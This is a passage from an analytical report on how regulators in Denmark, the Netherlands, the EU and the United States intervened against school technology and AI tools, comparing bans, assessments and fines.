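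The ban had lasted eight weeks, partly during the summer holidays. The authority gave the municipality two months to fix the problems and gave Aarhus, a much larger municipality, a similar order, the Danish news service DKNYT reported. In January 2024 the authority told 53 municipalities to bring their use of Google's products into line with the law. It objected mainly to Google using pupils' data to maintain and improve its own products. That June, Google promised the national association of municipalities that it would stop, and the authority accepted the solution. It still wanted clearer contracts and wanted municipalities to keep track of what happens to pupils' data when the terms change, according to DKNYT.

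In January 2026 the authority returned to the original purchases and seriously criticised 51 municipalities. According to Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026), it held that a public body may not lawfully buy and use a product if it can't establish what the product does with personal data. A vendor's refusal to explain this is therefore a reason not to buy. Missing information explains this case better than adoption pressure does, though the municipalities had chosen to go ahead without that information.

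Dutch schools got new terms from Google sooner, and without having to stop using its products. A privacy assessment commissioned by two Dutch universities had found serious risks in Google Workspace for Education, including that Google decided for itself how to use data about what people did in the software. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the product before the next school year unless Google resolved the problems. That July, the organisations that negotiate technology contracts for Dutch schools and universities reached an agreement with Google that allows it to process personal data only on the institutions' behalf and for agreed purposes.

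The Dutch had a list of specific faults, a deadline and a single negotiating team for the whole country. Any of these could explain why they succeeded faster than Helsingør, which at first faced both the regulator and Google largely on its own.

### The European Union's AI Act

The privacy cases began with tools that schools were already using. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for some uses of AI before a school adopts them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer the emotions of pupils or staff from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A school may not, for example, use a webcam program that rates how bored its pupils look. The ban probably doesn't cover software that infers frustration from the wording of a pupil's messages, because wording is not biometric data.

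The Act treats four other uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets a place at a school or on a course
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including to decide what they study next
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

This list will usually include essay graders but not lesson planners. Adaptive tutors are harder to classify because many evaluate a pupil's answers to choose the next exercise. The list covers monitoring only during tests, so it leaves out software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm.

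Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. A school has to follow the provider's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. The school also has to tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public schools must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

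These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready, and partly because companies had lobbied for a delay. Systems intended for public authorities and already on the market by then have until August 2030, unless their makers change them significantly. A vendor that sells a grading tool to schools in 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply than one that launches a similar tool in 2028.

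For the education uses, providers check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. National authorities can demand the documents and order a system off the market. How well the Act protects pupils will depend heavily on whether those authorities have enough staff to read what providers send them.

### American enforcement

The United States has no general privacy regulator like those in Europe. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against vendors that mislead customers or break the law on children's online privacy. It usually acts long after schools have adopted the product.

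In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of collecting children's data without valid parental consent and using it for advertising. Edmodo had relied on schools to obtain consent without giving them the information they needed to do so properly. The company agreed to a $6 million penalty but could not pay it, and had already stopped operating in the United States.

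In December 2025 the FTC took action against Illuminate Education, which stores pupils' records, over a breach four years earlier that exposed the data of about 10 million pupils. According to the complaint, the intruder used the login of an employee who had left the company more than three years before. The proposed order required the company to run a proper security programme and delete data it no longer needed. The order came too late for the pupils whose records had leaked, though it may protect pupils in future.

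State laws can impose duties earlier. New York's main law on pupil data imposes security requirements on companies that handle it, according to the New York State Education Department. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, which is a much weaker check because a district can adopt a policy without testing any product.

### Forbidding a tool and requiring an assessment

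| Tool and place | Power used | Timing | Length of the stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inBloom, New York | State law against sharing pupil data | Before general use | Permanent | inBloom closed within weeks |
| Facial recognition, Lockport | State moratorium, then an order from the education commissioner | Almost a year after launch | 33 months, then a ban with no end date | The district stopped using a $2.7 million system |
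| Facial recognition, Skellefteå | Fine and warning under the GDPR | After the pilot, before wider use | No end date | A court confirmed the fine |
| Google products, Helsingør | Ban under the GDPR | After years of use | Eight weeks | Google changed its practices in 2024 |
| Google Workspace, Netherlands | Privacy assessment and the regulator's advice to stop | During use | No stop | Google accepted new terms in 2021 |
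| Edmodo, United States | FTC complaint and court order | After years of use | Edmodo had already left the market | The company could not pay the penalty |

In these cases, bans stopped tools more reliably than requirements to assess them. Helsingør is the closest to a direct comparison because it faced both. The municipality was still in breach ten months after it was ordered to assess the risks, but it identified the faults itself within eight weeks of the ban. In Skellefteå, the duty to assess led only to a document stating that no special assessment was necessary. In Lockport, the education department reviewed the tool and allowed it after the district changed its policy.

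Fines seem to matter less than orders to stop a deployment. By May 2026, European regulators had imposed 327 GDPR fines on public bodies and educational institutions, totaling more than €37 million, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Public Sector & Education* (2026). The average fine was about €113,000, which a large city could absorb much more easily than the loss of all its pupils' laptops.

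But these cases understate how well assessments work, because a district that assesses a tool and quietly drops it never needs a regulator to step in and so doesn't appear in the table. Assessments also make bans more precise. New York's moratorium at first covered nearly every biometric tool, and the state narrowed it to facial recognition after a study. Dutch negotiators learned from an assessment what to demand. A rule that forbids use until someone has completed an adequate assessment combines the advantages of bans and assessments, provided that someone outside the district decides what is adequate.

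### Privacy and learning

Nearly all of these interventions concerned pupils' data. The GDPR does not require Google's software to improve learning, and the FTC did not examine whether Edmodo improved grades. The two New York laws addressed privacy, civil rights and safety. Most of these authorities would accept a tool that fully protects pupils' data, even if it does their thinking for them.

Two of the regulators considered whether the tool was useful. New York's commissioner weighed the lack of evidence that facial recognition prevents violence, and the Swedish authority asked whether the school could take attendance in another way.

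The AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. This should help a pupil who gets the wrong grade from an essay grader, but the Act does not require evidence that the grader helps anyone write better. South Korea's 2025 law removed teaching software from the official list of textbooks, but it followed an election rather than a trial of the software. For now, schools and education ministries are mostly responsible for dealing with harm to learning.

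### What the delays cost

New York's 33-month moratorium stopped low-risk uses along with facial recognition. Foss's examples include letting pupils pay for lunch with a fingerprint or unlock a tablet. The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) criticizes the law for banning biometric technology regardless of type or purpose, and notes that the state's school boards association had opposed it. The late study added at least 13 months to the moratorium, since the commissioner could otherwise have acted in July 2022. Legislators could have kept many of the low-risk uses legal by exempting fingerprint readers from the start.

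The $2.7 million spent in Lockport was a cost of checking too late, not of the ban. If the state had reviewed privacy and effectiveness before approving the money, the district could have spent its share on something else. The order did discourage other schools from copying Lockport, because it denied them reimbursement for facial recognition bought after the moratorium began.

Streichenberger called inBloom's closure "a real missed opportunity for teachers", according to WNYC's *Sun Sets on Controversial Student Data Project inBloom* (2014). Davis and Molnar reported in *New York Seeks an Alternative to inBloom* (2014) that New York still had to find a way to collect and analyse the data it considered essential. Nobody knows how much pupils lost, because inBloom closed before anyone had shown that it improved their learning.

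Letting a tool continue also has a drawback. After the Danish authority suspended its ban, 21 months passed before Google agreed to stop using pupils' data for its own products. Reinstating the ban immediately would have ended that use sooner, but it would have left pupils without the laptops and software their lessons relied on.

### Whether the law comes late and favours large vendors

It is largely true that legal action comes late. The Danish case took more than six years from the father's complaint to the 2026 decision, longer than many AI products have existed. Parents who sue over monitoring software also wait years for a verdict. City moratoria, by contrast, took effect within days.

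The inBloom case gives some support to the claim that regulation helps large companies. inBloom's founders wanted to give smaller developers access to a market dominated by a few big publishers. A post on the education technology blog FunnyMonkey argued that New York's withdrawal would instead give established companies such as Pearson a chance to sell data systems directly to districts. Pupils' data would still go to vendors, under contracts that many districts write badly. Bulger and colleagues found that schools did move towards closed commercial systems, bought piece by piece. They also thought inBloom's openness had exposed it to scrutiny that private companies escaped, which would mean that the law stopped the project that was easiest to inspect.

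Large companies can also afford the lawyers and documentation needed to comply with rules such as the AI Act. Google was able to keep its Danish customers through two years of negotiations that might have ruined a start-up. The Act allows small companies to provide simpler documentation to reduce the burden, but this cannot remove it.

However, the companies that had to change in Denmark and the Netherlands were large. Google gave up some uses of pupils' data, which no single school could have forced it to do. Common rules can also help small vendors, which would otherwise have to meet different demands from hundreds of districts.

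A decision that comes too late for one district can still help others that have not yet deployed a tool. The 2026 Danish ruling, for example, applies to products that municipalities have not bought yet, including AI tools. Schools can also consult the regulator before a pilot, as Skellefteå could have done. That might take 14 weeks, but the Swedish board spent two years defending its three-week trial.

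Rules that govern a use of technology can also outlast the products that prompted them. New York's order bans facial recognition in schools whichever company makes it, so a software update does not make the order obsolete. The evidence behind the ban may become outdated before the order does. An industry representative told Foss that unequal error rates between demographic groups were "mostly a solved problem". If the representative is right, the commissioner can replace the order, but the order sets no date for a review.
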